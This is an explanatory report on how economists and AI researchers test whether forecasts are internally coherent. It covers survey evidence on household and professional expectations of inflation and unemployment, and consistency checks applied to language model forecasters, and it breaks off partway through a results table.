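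The shortfall from 8% to 6% means little, because the checks overlap. The Phillips curve and Taylor rule checks both use the consumer's answers on inflation and unemployment. Counting the possible answers shows that random answers would pass all three checks 3.7% of the time, about a fifth less often than if the checks were independent. Reducing 8% by a fifth gives about 6.5%, close to the actual 6%.

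For professionals, the same multiplication gives about 21%, well below the actual 31%. Their passes do tend to occur together, as they would if many professionals used something like the textbook model. Timing could also produce this pattern, because in some quarters the news points to falling inflation, rising unemployment and lower interest rates, and then almost any sensible set of forecasts passes.

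The individual checks are also cruder than the percentages suggest. For the Fisher equation, Dräger and colleagues use income in place of interest. They subtract a consumer's expected price rise from their expected income rise, and compare the sign of the result with the consumer's answer on whether income will rise more than prices, less, or about the same. Someone who expects income to rise by 3% and prices by 2% fails if they answer "about the same". By the paper's counts, only about 9% of consumers contradicted themselves outright, by saying that income would rise more than prices when their numbers implied it would rise less, or the reverse. Most of the other failures are near misses like the "about the same" example.

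The Phillips curve check is too lenient in one respect, because it passes consumers who expect both inflation and unemployment to stay the same. They account for about two-thirds of the passes. Only 11% of all consumers expected inflation and unemployment to move in opposite directions, while 19% expected them to move the same way, usually up. Anyone who expects both to rise fails the Phillips curve check and the Taylor rule check, whatever they say about interest rates. But an oil shock can raise both inflation and unemployment, and these consumers may have had one in mind.

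Forecasters whose predictions fit theory are only modestly more accurate. Consumers who passed the Phillips curve check had inflation errors 1.4 points larger than professionals' errors, while the gap was 2.3 points for consumers who failed. But many who passed had simply forecast no change in inflation, which is often a good guess. Passing the Fisher or Taylor check made almost no difference. Clements found that professionals who believed strongly in the Phillips curve made better inflation forecasts for the current quarter but not for later ones.

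### Long-run relations

Other relations concern the long run. In standard growth models, output, consumption and investment share one trend. Consumption may grow faster than output for a few years, but the ratio of consumption to output eventually returns to a stable average. Economists call such variables *cointegrated*. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast disagreement about long-run macroeconomic relationships* that if forecasters have rational expectations in such a model, their forecasts must be cointegrated as well. If $\hat{y}$ is the forecast of the logarithm of output and $\hat{c}$ is the forecast of the logarithm of consumption, the gap $\hat{y} - \hat{c}$ may drift for a while but must return to a stable average.

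One study tested the forecasts of 21 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each of whom had answered for more than 60 quarters, at four horizons, for a total of 84 cases. Depending on the statistical test, it found no link between output and consumption forecasts in 67 to 79% of cases, and none between output and investment forecasts in 74 to 92%. Two of the three tests start by assuming there is no link, so they can easily miss a real one when the series is short or noisy. The third starts by assuming there is a link, and it still gives figures of 67% and 74%, the lowest of the three, so weak tests can't explain the whole result.

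The result is still puzzling. Forecasters know roughly what output and consumption were last quarter, so their forecasts for next quarter can't be far from the actual levels. If the actual ratio keeps returning to its average, the forecast ratio should too, almost regardless of the forecaster's model. Measurement problems may partly explain the result. The survey's base year for prices changed several times, so the researchers had to convert the forecasts to a common base. They also had to use inflation-adjusted quantities, although money values would suit these ratios better. Even in the actual data, the link between output and investment is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

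### Do revisions fit together?

Coherence can also be tested without a textbook coefficient. In *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019) propose two conditions on how forecasters use their own interest rate forecasts. Let $\Delta\hat{f}$ be the revision to an interest rate forecast, $\Delta\hat{x}$ the revision to a forecast of another variable, such as unemployment, for the same quarter, and $e_x$ the outcome of that variable minus its forecast.

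- *Absorption* requires the two revisions to move together, so that $E[\Delta\hat{x}\,\Delta\hat{f}] \neq 0$.
- *Fidelity* requires the interest rate revision to be useless for predicting the unemployment error, so that $E[e_x\,\Delta\hat{f}] = 0$.

Suppose a forecaster raises the interest rate forecast by one percentage point and lowers the unemployment forecast by 0.2 points, which satisfies absorption. If unemployment regularly turns out lower than forecast after such revisions, the forecaster should have lowered the unemployment forecast further, and fidelity fails. The researchers control for recessions. When testing fidelity, they also control for the error in the interest rate forecast, so that it isn't counted as an error in how the forecaster relates interest rates to unemployment.

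Berge and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts from 1984 to 2011 by the Federal Reserve's staff, the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private analysts and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Absorption generally held. When Blue Chip forecasters raised their forecast of the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead by one point, they lowered their unemployment forecast by 0.23 points and raised their inflation forecast by 0.13. The directions of these changes are consistent with a central bank that raises rates in response to a strong economy. They are little evidence of what the forecasters think an unexpected rate rise would do, and Berge and colleagues don't interpret them causally.

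Fidelity mostly held too. The clearest exception involves two interest rates. When participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters raised their forecast of the three-month rate by a point, their forecast of the ten-year rate three quarters ahead was about 0.57 points too high. They may have overestimated how closely long rates follow short ones or missed the decline in long-term rates over those years.

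Absorption is an easy test to pass, because a general change of mood would also make forecasts move together. Fidelity is a harder test, but it compares forecasts with outcomes, so a forecaster who consistently applies a false model will make predictable errors and fail it.

### A coherent forecaster can fail

The main weakness of the textbook tests is that they measure agreement with the researcher's theory. Consider the law of motion with invented numbers from the start of this report, in which inflation above its average pushes up unemployment in the next period. If inflation starts 2 points above average and unemployment starts at its average, the forecasts are:

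| Distance from average | Now | Next period | Two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| Unemployment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

If inflation starts 2 points below average, every sign flips. A forecaster who always used this law would be perfectly coherent. But across these starting points, high inflation forecasts go with high unemployment forecasts, so the simplest of Casey's equations, which regresses one on the other, gives the wrong sign for a Phillips curve. The same forecaster passes with another of his equations, which uses expected changes, because inflation falls by 0.4 points in the next period while unemployment rises by 0.2. A coherent forecaster can therefore pass or fail depending on how the researcher writes the curve.

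Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who fail their test may be using other models without a common trend. A forecast that fails can even be correct if the economy itself departs from the textbook relation. Between August 2003 and December 2005 the Federal Reserve departed from the Taylor rule, and Dräger and colleagues found that the share of consumers whose expectations were consistent with the rule began to drop in that period. Some of those consumers may have noticed the change in policy.

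A forecaster's predictions can also follow a textbook relation without coming from one coherent model. Someone could use Okun's law to calculate each year's unemployment from that year's growth, but take the growth forecasts for different years from sources that contradict each other. A language model trained on many textbooks might likewise apply Okun's law when a prompt mentions growth and unemployment together, but not when the questions come in separate sessions.

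In a special survey that Clements cites, 20 of 25 professional forecasters said they adjust a mathematical model's output with their own judgment, and four said they rely on experience and intuition alone. The adjustments might correct a bad model or break the links between variables in a good one, and comparing the forecasts with textbook coefficients can't show which happened. A test of coherence has to let each forecaster's coefficients take any value and check whether the same coefficients account for all of that forecaster's answers. Hou and Wang's joint-learning test is a step in this direction, because it uses households' own forecasts and errors to infer the links they perceive.

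## A joint test of households' inflation and unemployment expectations

American households that expect higher inflation also tend to expect higher unemployment. Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Attention-Driven Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, found that people in the Michigan survey who thought unemployment would rise over the next year forecast about 2 percentage points more inflation than people who thought it would fall. Part of this gap arises because some people are more pessimistic in general. But the survey interviews some respondents again six months later, and when Kamdar and Ray compared each person's answers across the two interviews, a gap of about 0.7 points remained. Professional forecasters showed the opposite pattern, with each extra point of unemployment in their year-ahead forecasts going with about 0.13 points less inflation.

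Actual inflation and unemployment have not moved together like this in recent decades. Hou and Wang report a correlation of −0.32 between inflation and the change in unemployment from 1984 to 2023, excluding the pandemic year 2021. The correlation between average forecasts of these two quantities was −0.03 for professionals and 0.14 for households.

Households' expectations of inflation and unemployment may be correlated because households believe that inflation leads to unemployment, or because they see no such link but get gloomy news that mixes the two. We can't tell which from the correlation, so Hou and Wang's joint-learning test uses households' forecast errors. A household that overestimates inflation and believes that inflation leads to unemployment should later overestimate unemployment too.

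### How a mistake carries over

Let $x_t$ be a pair of numbers: inflation and the change in the unemployment rate in quarter $t$. Next quarter's pair depends on this quarter's through the actual law of motion $A$, plus unpredictable shocks $w$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_{t+1}$$

Households don't observe $x_t$ directly. They get news $s_t$ about it:

$$s_t = G x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrix $G$ describes what each piece of news is about. If $G$ is *diagonal* (zero everywhere except on the line from top left to bottom right), one piece of news concerns only inflation and the other only unemployment. Otherwise, at least one piece concerns both. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ includes both individual households' misreadings and errors that reach every household. The matrix $R$ gives the size of the noise and shows whether the two pieces of news tend to be wrong in the same direction.

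Let $f_t$ be the forecast of $x_t$ that a household made a quarter earlier. Given that forecast, it expected the news to be $Gf_t$. It corrects its view by some fraction of the surprise, and then applies its perceived law of motion $\hat{A}$ to get the next forecast:

$$f_{t+1} = \hat{A}\left[f_t + K(s_t - G f_t)\right]$$

$K$, the *Kalman gain*, holds the weights on the surprise. The noisier the news, the smaller the weights.

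Now write $e_t = x_t - f_t$ for the forecast error. The surprise $s_t - Gf_t$ equals $Ge_t + \varepsilon_t$, and substituting this into the updating rule gives

$$e_{t+1} = \hat{A}(I-KG)\,e_t + (A-\hat{A})\,x_t + w_{t+1} - \hat{A}K\varepsilon_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. $I-KG$ is the part of the old mistake that survives the news, and $\hat{A}$ carries it into the next forecast. The term $(A-\hat{A})x_t$ appears because a household with the wrong law of motion makes errors that depend on the state of the economy. The last two terms are new shocks and noise, which nobody could have predicted from earlier errors.

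With one variable, if a household thinks inflation has a persistence of 0.8 and corrects half of its mistake when news arrives, the coefficient is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the share of the mistake that carries over to the next quarter. With two variables, $\hat{A}(I-KG)$ has four entries. The diagonal entries show how mistakes about each variable persist. The other two, the *cross terms*, show whether mistakes about one variable lead to mistakes about the other.

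### Perceived links and mixed news

Take a household that uses the invented law of motion from the start of this report, in which inflation pushes up unemployment by 0.1 and unemployment has no effect on inflation. If it gets separate news about each variable and corrects half of each mistake, then

$$\hat{A}(I-KG) = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}\times 0.5=\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0\\0.05&0.35\end{pmatrix}$$

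A 1-point mistake about inflation leads to a 0.05-point mistake about unemployment, in the same direction, a quarter later. Mistakes about unemployment have no effect on the inflation forecast.

Another household perceives no link, so its $\hat{A}$ is diagonal, but its only news is a single gloomy index that adds inflation and unemployment together. Suppose it is equally unsure about both variables and the noise is just as large. It then puts a third of any surprise down to inflation, a third down to unemployment and the rest down to noise. If inflation turns out 1 point higher than it forecast and unemployment is as forecast, it raises both estimates by a third of a point. It still underestimates inflation, by two-thirds of a point, and now overestimates unemployment, by a third. The matrix is

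$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3\\-1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.53&-0.27\\-0.23&0.47\end{pmatrix}$$

and both cross terms are negative.

Correlated noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a household gets separate news about each variable but knows that its sources tend to exaggerate both at once. The inflation figure is higher than expected, and the unemployment figure is as expected. If exaggeration had caused the high inflation figure, the unemployment figure would probably be too high as well, so the household suspects that true unemployment is a little lower than reported. It lowers its unemployment forecast and raises its inflation forecast too little. If inflation really has risen, both forecasts are now too low, and both cross terms are positive.

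Hou and Wang prove four general results. They assume that households expect the economy to settle down after a shock, that each piece of news rises with the variable it is mainly about, and that before any news arrives, a household's uncertainty about inflation is unrelated to its uncertainty about unemployment.

1. If households see the economy perfectly and know its true law of motion, the whole matrix is zero. Past errors predict nothing.
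2. If households perceive no link, separate news with unrelated noise makes both cross terms zero. With mixed news or correlated noise, the cross terms are either both zero or have the same sign.
3. If the cross terms have opposite signs, $\hat{A}$ is not diagonal, so households perceive a link, whatever their news is like.
4. If the news is separate and its noise unrelated, each cross term has the same sign as the matching entry of $\hat{A}$.

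The third result is the second in reverse. By the same logic, one zero and one non-zero cross term also imply a perceived link. The researcher doesn't need to know the true $A$ for any of the four results.

In the table below, $\beta_{12}$ is the effect of a past unemployment error on the next inflation error, and $\beta_{21}$ is the effect of a past inflation error on the next unemployment error.

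| What households believe and hear | $\beta_{12}$ | $\beta_{21}$ |
|---|---|---|
| True law of motion, perfect information | 0 | 0 |
| No perceived link, separate news | 0 | 0 |
| No perceived link, news that rises with both variables | negative | negative |
| No perceived link, noise that pushes both the same way | positive | positive |
| Belief that inflation raises unemployment, separate news | 0 | positive |

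The first two rows differ on the diagonal, where perfect information gives zeros and noisy news gives values between 0 and 1.

### The regressions

The Michigan survey asks about the next 12 months, so Hou and Wang regress each year-ahead error on the errors of forecasts made a quarter earlier, controlling for recent inflation and unemployment. When $\hat{A}$ is diagonal, moving from quarterly to yearly errors changes the size of the cross terms but not their signs. With 152 quarterly observations from 1984 to 2023, they estimate (standard errors in brackets):

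| | Households | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation error on inflation error, $\beta_{11}$ | 0.64 (0.080) | 0.79 (0.064) |
| Past unemployment error on inflation error, $\beta_{12}$ | −0.11 (0.076) | 0.19 (0.117) |
| Past inflation error on unemployment error, $\beta_{21}$ | 0.13 (0.033) | 0.05 (0.034) |
| Past unemployment error on unemployment error, $\beta_{22}$ | 0.71 (0.044) | 0.63 (0.060) |

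Households and professionals both tend to repeat their errors in forecasting each variable, as people with noisy information would. Households' inflation errors also carry over to unemployment. When their average forecast overestimates inflation by 1 point, their next average forecast tends to overestimate the change in unemployment by 0.13 points. For professionals, errors in forecasting one variable don't significantly predict later errors in forecasting the other.

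The positive $\beta_{21}$ is about four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence against the gloomy index as the only explanation, because the index alone would make $\beta_{21}$ negative. Correlated noise is harder to exclude because it also makes $\beta_{21}$ positive. Hou and Wang write that general pessimism of either kind would make both cross terms negative, but their sign table shows two positive terms when noise moves both pieces of news in the same direction.

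The conclusion then depends on $\beta_{12}$, which is not significantly different from zero. A true value of zero would still imply that households perceive a link. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.04, so $\beta_{12}$ could also be slightly positive, in which case they need not perceive one. A negative estimate of this size can easily arise by chance. In one of the paper's simulations, with the same number of quarters and a true $\beta_{12}$ of zero, the regression produced an estimate of −0.14.

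The sizes of the cross terms provide some further help. If $\hat{A}$ is diagonal, the proof of the second result implies that

$$\frac{\beta_{12}}{\beta_{21}} \approx \frac{a_\pi\,\sigma_\pi^2}{a_u\,\sigma_u^2}$$

where $a_\pi$ and $a_u$ are the perceived persistence of inflation and unemployment changes, and $\sigma_\pi^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$ measure how uncertain households are about each before news arrives. If the two are similar in both respects, $\beta_{12}$ should be close to $\beta_{21}$, or about 0.13. The estimate is roughly three standard errors below that. To explain the results, correlated noise would require households to be much surer about inflation than about unemployment. The evidence points the other way, if anything. Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2019), in *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, found that the gap between households' average forecast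 and a statistical one varied about twice as much for inflation as for unemployment.

The difference between households and professionals is less clear than the significance stars make it look. The estimate of $\beta_{21}$ is 0.13 for households and 0.05 for professionals, a difference of 0.08. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.047, so the difference would not quite be significant at the 5% level.

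### Turning "more" and "less" into numbers

The household figures for unemployment are partly constructed. Michigan's respondents answer only "more", "about the same" or "less", but calculating a forecast error requires a number. Hou and Wang assume that people's expectations in each quarter follow a bell curve, and that everyone answers "about the same" if they expect a change within a certain band. The shares of each answer then determine the average. Suppose the band runs from a fall of half a point to a rise of half a point, 40% of people answer "more" and 10% answer "less". The only bell curve that fits these shares has an average of about 0.33 points and a standard deviation of about 0.65.

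The survey has no information on the band's width, so Hou and Wang take the scale from professionals' expectations. They assume that the average levels and spreads of inflation and unemployment expectations have the same ratio for households as for professionals. This is a strong assumption in a study of how the two groups differ. If the scale is wrong, the measured error includes part of the forecast.

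As a check, they applied the method to inflation, for which households do give numbers. The constructed series had a correlation of 0.95 with the true average. This suggests that the method tracks rises and falls well, but the correlation would be just as high if the series had the wrong scale. The method also works only for groups, so the main test uses average forecasts and can't show that any particular household perceives the link.

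### Estimating the perceived law of motion

The sign test also assumes that a household's uncertainty about inflation is unrelated to its uncertainty about unemployment. But years of reading news that mixes the two should make these uncertainties related. For example, if a household knows only the sum of two numbers, then the higher one is, the lower the other must be. Hou and Wang acknowledge the problem and drop the assumption in a second exercise, which estimates $\hat{A}$ itself.

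The updating rule, averaged over households, says that the new forecast depends on the old forecast and on the actual state of the economy:

$$f_{t+1} = B f_t + C x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad B=\hat{A}(I-KG), \quad C=\hat{A}KG$$

Adding the two matrices gives $B + C = \hat{A}$, because the terms involving $K$ and $G$ cancel. If the old forecast was exactly right, then $f_t = x_t$ and the next forecast is $(B+C)x_t$ on average. The household has nothing to correct, so it just applies its law of motion, $\hat{A}$. Hou and Wang can therefore estimate $\hat{A}$ without knowing how noisy or mixed the news is. At the same time, they estimate $A$ from the outcomes. They then compare the bottom left entries, $\hat{A}_{21}$ and $A_{21}$, which give the perceived and actual effect of inflation on the next change in unemployment.

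| | Years | Perceived, $\hat{A}_{21}$ | Actual, $A_{21}$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1984–2023 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Households | 1984–2019 | 0.189 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Households | 1990–2018 | 0.271 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| Professionals | 1984–2023 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.293 |
| Professionals | 1984–2019 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.811 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much excess of $\hat{A}_{21}$ over $A_{21}$ if there were no true excess. Hou and Wang write that they easily reject "no excess" at the 5% level for households in the full sample, but the p-value is 0.057, slightly above the cutoff. The result is much clearer without the pandemic years, when unemployment changed so sharply that a few quarters could dominate the estimates.

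The full sample provides good evidence that households perceive a link between inflation and rising unemployment, since their $\hat{A}_{21}$ is about three standard errors above zero, with a standard error of 0.044. The claim that they exaggerate the link is borderline in the full sample but well supported before the pandemic. Higher inflation did tend to precede rising unemployment to some extent, as $A_{21}$ is 0.062 with a standard error of 0.022 in the data for 1984 to 2019.

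The estimates of $A_{21}$ differ slightly between households and professionals even though both groups live in the same economy, presumably because Hou and Wang estimate $A$ jointly with each group's forecasts. Small gaps like this one are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The other cross entry for households, $\hat{A}_{12}$, is −0.149 with a standard error of 0.082. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that households also believe rising unemployment brings inflation down, as in the Phillips curve, but it is too imprecise to rely on and shrinks in the samples without the pandemic.

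Households might sensibly expect inflation to be followed by higher unemployment because the central bank will raise interest rates in response. Hou and Wang reply that the actual law of motion already includes the effects of whatever the central bank did. Monetary policy can therefore explain why $\hat{A}_{21}$ is positive, but it can explain an exaggerated link only if households overestimate how strongly the bank reacts or how much its reaction raises unemployment. Hou and Wang leave interest rates out of the model and treat $\hat{A}$ as a summary of every reason households may have. An entry in $\hat{A}$ therefore represents a belief about what follows what, which may or may not be a belief about causes.

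### What happens when people hear news

If households believe that inflation affects unemployment, inflation news should change both forecasts, while job news should change only the unemployment forecast. The Michigan survey includes a question about what economic news people have heard in the last few months, which gives a rough measure of their information. Hou and Wang compared the same people's answers at different times and removed changes common to everyone.

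People who had heard bad inflation news expected 0.43 points more inflation, and their unemployment answers were 0.06 higher on a scale where "less" is −1 and "more" is 1. Bad employment news raised the unemployment answer by 0.10 but had no significant effect on expected inflation. The two forecasts were also more closely connected among people who had heard bad inflation news. For people who had heard no news about inflation, jobs or interest rates, a one-step rise in the unemployment answer went with 0.36 points more expected inflation. That figure was twice as high for people who had heard bad inflation news, and only about 0.16 for those who had heard bad employment news.

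This fits a one-way link well, but news about topics other than inflation also moves both forecasts. Bad news about particular industries raised expected inflation by 0.11 points and the unemployment answer by 0.08, and bad news about the government raised them by 0.21 and 0.10. Neither topic is obviously about prices, so general pessimism seems to affect both forecasts too.

Hou and Wang also analysed about 150,000 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published between 1984 and 2022. Coverage of inflation and coverage of unemployment did not rise and fall together, so joint coverage can't be what moves both expectations. When the newspaper covered inflation more, more people reported bad news about prices, but the number reporting good news hardly ever rose. Articles were more likely to mention both subjects when inflation was high, but not when unemployment was high.

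Hou and Wang suggest that inflation news brings to mind a story in which high inflation means a bad economy. The same finding could support the rival explanation. If newspapers discuss inflation and unemployment together mainly when inflation is high, that is also when readers get mixed news. The model can't represent this because it keeps $G$ fixed.

### Other explanations of the link

Kamdar and Ray explain the puzzle solely through the information households gather. The households in their model know how the economy works but have limited attention. Those who live on wages suffer most in recessions caused by supply problems, when output falls and prices rise. In a recession caused by weak demand, inflation falls too, which limits the harm. These households therefore watch for supply problems, and any bad sign raises their forecasts of both inflation and unemployment, even though they know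 that weak demand lowers inflation.

In slides from June 2024, Hou and Wang represent this kind of choice as a single piece of mixed news, which would make both cross terms negative. The positive $\beta_{21}$ counts against this version. Kamdar and Ray's full model is harder to dismiss because in it households choose what to learn and know that the same shocks drive inflation and unemployment, so their uncertainty about the two is related. The estimates of $\hat{A}$ are better evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If households know how the economy works, $\hat{A}_{21}$ should equal $A_{21}$, so the choice depends on comparing them, which gives 0.057 in the full sample and 0.018 before the pandemic.

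Bhandari and colleagues instead propose that households are pessimistic, giving too much weight to bad outcomes, and that the degree of pessimism varies over time. Between 1982 and 2015, households' average forecasts exceeded a statistical forecast by 1.25 percentage points for inflation and 0.58 percentage points for unemployment, and both gaps widened in recessions. Pessimism that lasted several quarters would keep both forecasts too high during that time. Errors about each variable would then probably predict errors about the other in the same direction, making both cross terms positive. Hou and Wang's propositions don't cover this case because the shared noise in their model lasts only one quarter. The evidence against this explanation is again $\beta_{12}$, which is imprecisely estimated.

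Other evidence suggests that the link runs in both directions. Mitra and Singh (2026), in *What Determines Household Expectations?*, compared Michigan interviews from the weeks before and after an official data release. They measured surprises against professional economists' forecasts. Between 1997 and 2019, unemployment above those forecasts raised households' expected inflation, while the overall effect of inflation surprises was smaller and not significant. When they instead assumed that households expect the last figure to repeat, both kinds of news had significant effects.

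This conflicts with Hou and Wang's finding that bad job news doesn't change expected inflation. The difference in methods may matter. Mitra and Singh use the dates of announcements, which don't depend on what people remember, but the survey interviews only about 20 people a day, and different people before and after a release. If households do expect more inflation when unemployment rises, both cross terms could be positive, and their signs would no longer distinguish a perceived link from correlated noise.

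Asking people directly avoids much of this difficulty. The Bank of England's household survey asks whether Britain's economy would end up stronger or weaker if prices started to rise faster, or whether it would make little difference. Macaulay (2026), in *The Causal Effects of Heterogeneous Expectation Formation in General Equilibrium*, points out that people can answer without knowing anything about the current state of the economy, so the question measures their model separately from their information. From 2001 to 2019, "weaker" was the most common answer in every quarter. People may have meant that inflation damages the economy, or that it usually comes from something that does. Either would count as a perceived link in Hou and Wang's sense. This is probably the most direct evidence that mixed news is not the whole explanation, although it comes from another country and asks about the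 economy in general.

The answers also changed with inflation. According to Macaulay's fitted line, about 47% of people would answer "weaker" when inflation is zero and about 75% when it is 5%. Hou and Wang estimate a single $\hat{A}$ for four decades, but the belief it describes may have changed considerably over that time.

### A perceived link is not a single model

Even if households believe that inflation leads to unemployment, their forecasts may not all come from one law of motion. Neither of Hou and Wang's exercises tests whether they do, because Hou and Wang assume that one $\hat{A}$ exists and then examine what is in it.

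$B$ and $C$ have four entries each, so the regression of forecasts on old forecasts and outcomes produces eight coefficients. The model also has eight parameters to fit them with, four in $\hat{A}$ and four in $KG$. For almost any $B$ and $C$, we can set $\hat{A} = B + C$ and solve for a $KG$ that reproduces both. The forecasts would count as evidence against a single $\hat{A}$ only if they violated some further restriction, and this set-up doesn't impose one. If households used one law of motion in odd years and a very different one in even years, the regression would still return a blend of the two.

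The blend may also combine people with very different expectations. In *Subjective Models of Workers and Managers for Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bruschi, D’Acunto and colleagues surveyed 1,445 managers and 1,658 workers in New Zealand from October 2022. In both groups, about a third expected inflation to fall and unemployment to rise, and about a sixth expected the opposite. Around half expected both to move in the same direction, split evenly between up and down. These answers reflect what people had heard as well as what they believed, so they are an imperfect measure of people's models. Even so, with this much disagreement, it is risky to treat the average household's $\hat{A}$ as anybody's view.

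Hou and Wang also use forecasts for only one horizon, 12 months ahead, so they can't check whether forecasts for different horizons agree. Nor can they tell from zero cross terms whether a forecaster uses one coherent model or two separate ones. A forecaster can coherently believe that inflation and unemployment are unconnected. If the news about each is separate and the noise is unrelated, that forecaster's cross terms are zero, as are those of someone who uses one model for every inflation question and another for every unemployment question.

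## Logical checks on language model forecasters and attempts to repair failures

Researchers who test language models as forecasters mostly use simpler checks than Hou and Wang's. They ask a model two or more logically related questions, each in a separate session, and check whether its probabilities are consistent. They don't need to know what will happen or estimate a law of motion, so they can test forecasts of events years away and get the results the same day.

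*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks for systems that may come to know more than the people checking them. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever the truth is. One test case, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, plays better than any human but still sometimes contradicted itself. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling doesn't change the game, yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions the engine's evaluation changed by more than an eighth of its full range.

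They also put 380 forecasting questions, each in several versions, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 for 11% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's for 53%. GPT-4 also failed 59% of checks on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. This rate isn't comparable with the 11%, because the researchers took the square root of the gap for Bayes' rule, so any gap above 0.04 counted as a failure.

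### The ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process and put all the checks on a common scale. They start from a yes-or-no question and have GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write logically related ones, such as its opposite or a combination with a second question. They also have a language model score how relevant the two questions are to each other, to avoid combining unrelated ones. They then use a language model to remove groups of questions in which the logical relation doesn't hold. The forecaster answers each remaining question separately.

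Let $F(P)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to event $P$, and $F(Q \mid P)$ the probability it gives to $Q$ if $P$ happens.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\text{not } P) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If $P$ implies $Q$, then $F(P) \leq F(Q)$ |
| And | $F(P \text{ and } Q)$ is at most the smaller of $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$, and at least $F(P) + F(Q) - 1$ |
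| Or | $F(P \text{ or } Q)$ is at least the larger of $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$, and at most their sum |
| And-or | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \text{ and } Q) + F(P \text{ or } Q)$ |
| But | $F(P \text{ or } Q) = F(P) + F(Q \text{ but not } P)$ |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \text{ and } Q)$ |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events in a row |
| Expected evidence | $F(Q) = F(Q \mid P)\,F(P) + F(Q \mid \text{not } P)\,(1 - F(P))$ |

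Suppose $P$ is a rise in the central bank's interest rate this spring and $Q$ is a recession next year. A forecaster puts the probability of a rate rise at 0.4, and the probability of a recession at 0.3 if rates rise and 0.15 if they don't. The conditional check requires a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 that both happen. The expected evidence check requires an overall recession probability of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.21. If the forecaster gives 0.35 when asked directly about a recession, at least one of its four answers is wrong.

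All ten checks test probabilistic coherence, the weakest of the four requirements at the start of this report.

### Measuring a contradiction

To compare a failed negation with a failed conditional, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices in a betting market. The market pays by a logarithmic rule. A bettor who moves a price from $p_0$ to $p$ gains $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't, where either amount can be a loss. The violation is the arbitrage profit, the most that the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the questions in the group. For an event and its opposite, it is

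$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(P)\,(1-F(\text{not } P))} + \sqrt{(1-F(P))\,F(\text{not } P)}\right)$$

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, the two terms in the bracket are $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.548$ and $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.447$. They add up to about 0.995, so $V \approx 0.01$.

The bettor makes this gain by moving the first price from 0.6 to about 0.55 and the second from 0.5 to about 0.45, so that they add up to 1. If the event happens, the bettor loses about 0.086 on the first market and gains 0.096 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the bettor gains 0.117 on the first and loses 0.106 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

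A group of answers fails when $V$ is 0.01 or more, so this pair is right at the cutoff. The scale is far from linear. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 give a violation of only about 0.0001, while 0.89 and 0.01, which miss a total of 1 by the same ten points as the pair at the cutoff, give about 0.057. The larger violation makes sense for a bettor, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more than that between 50% and 60%. Each calculation covers only a handful of questions, although a bettor could in principle exploit all of a forecaster's answers at once.

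The second measure, called *frequentist*, allows for noise. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question, with a fresh set of simulations each time, and reports how often the event occurs. This forecaster has a consistent model, but its answers still vary a little by chance. A group of answers fails if this forecaster would produce so large a gap less than about 1% of the time. For negation, the two measures' cutoffs are nearly the same, since 0.5 and 0.59 just pass the frequentist test and 0.5 and 0.6 fail it.

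### Results from 2024

The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All concerned events between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, which removes lookahead bias. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of these models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning, making 15 forecasters in all. Nearly all the forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each check.

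OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of the time. The table shows its failure rates under the betting measure and the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. Since a lower Brier score is better, a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
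|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
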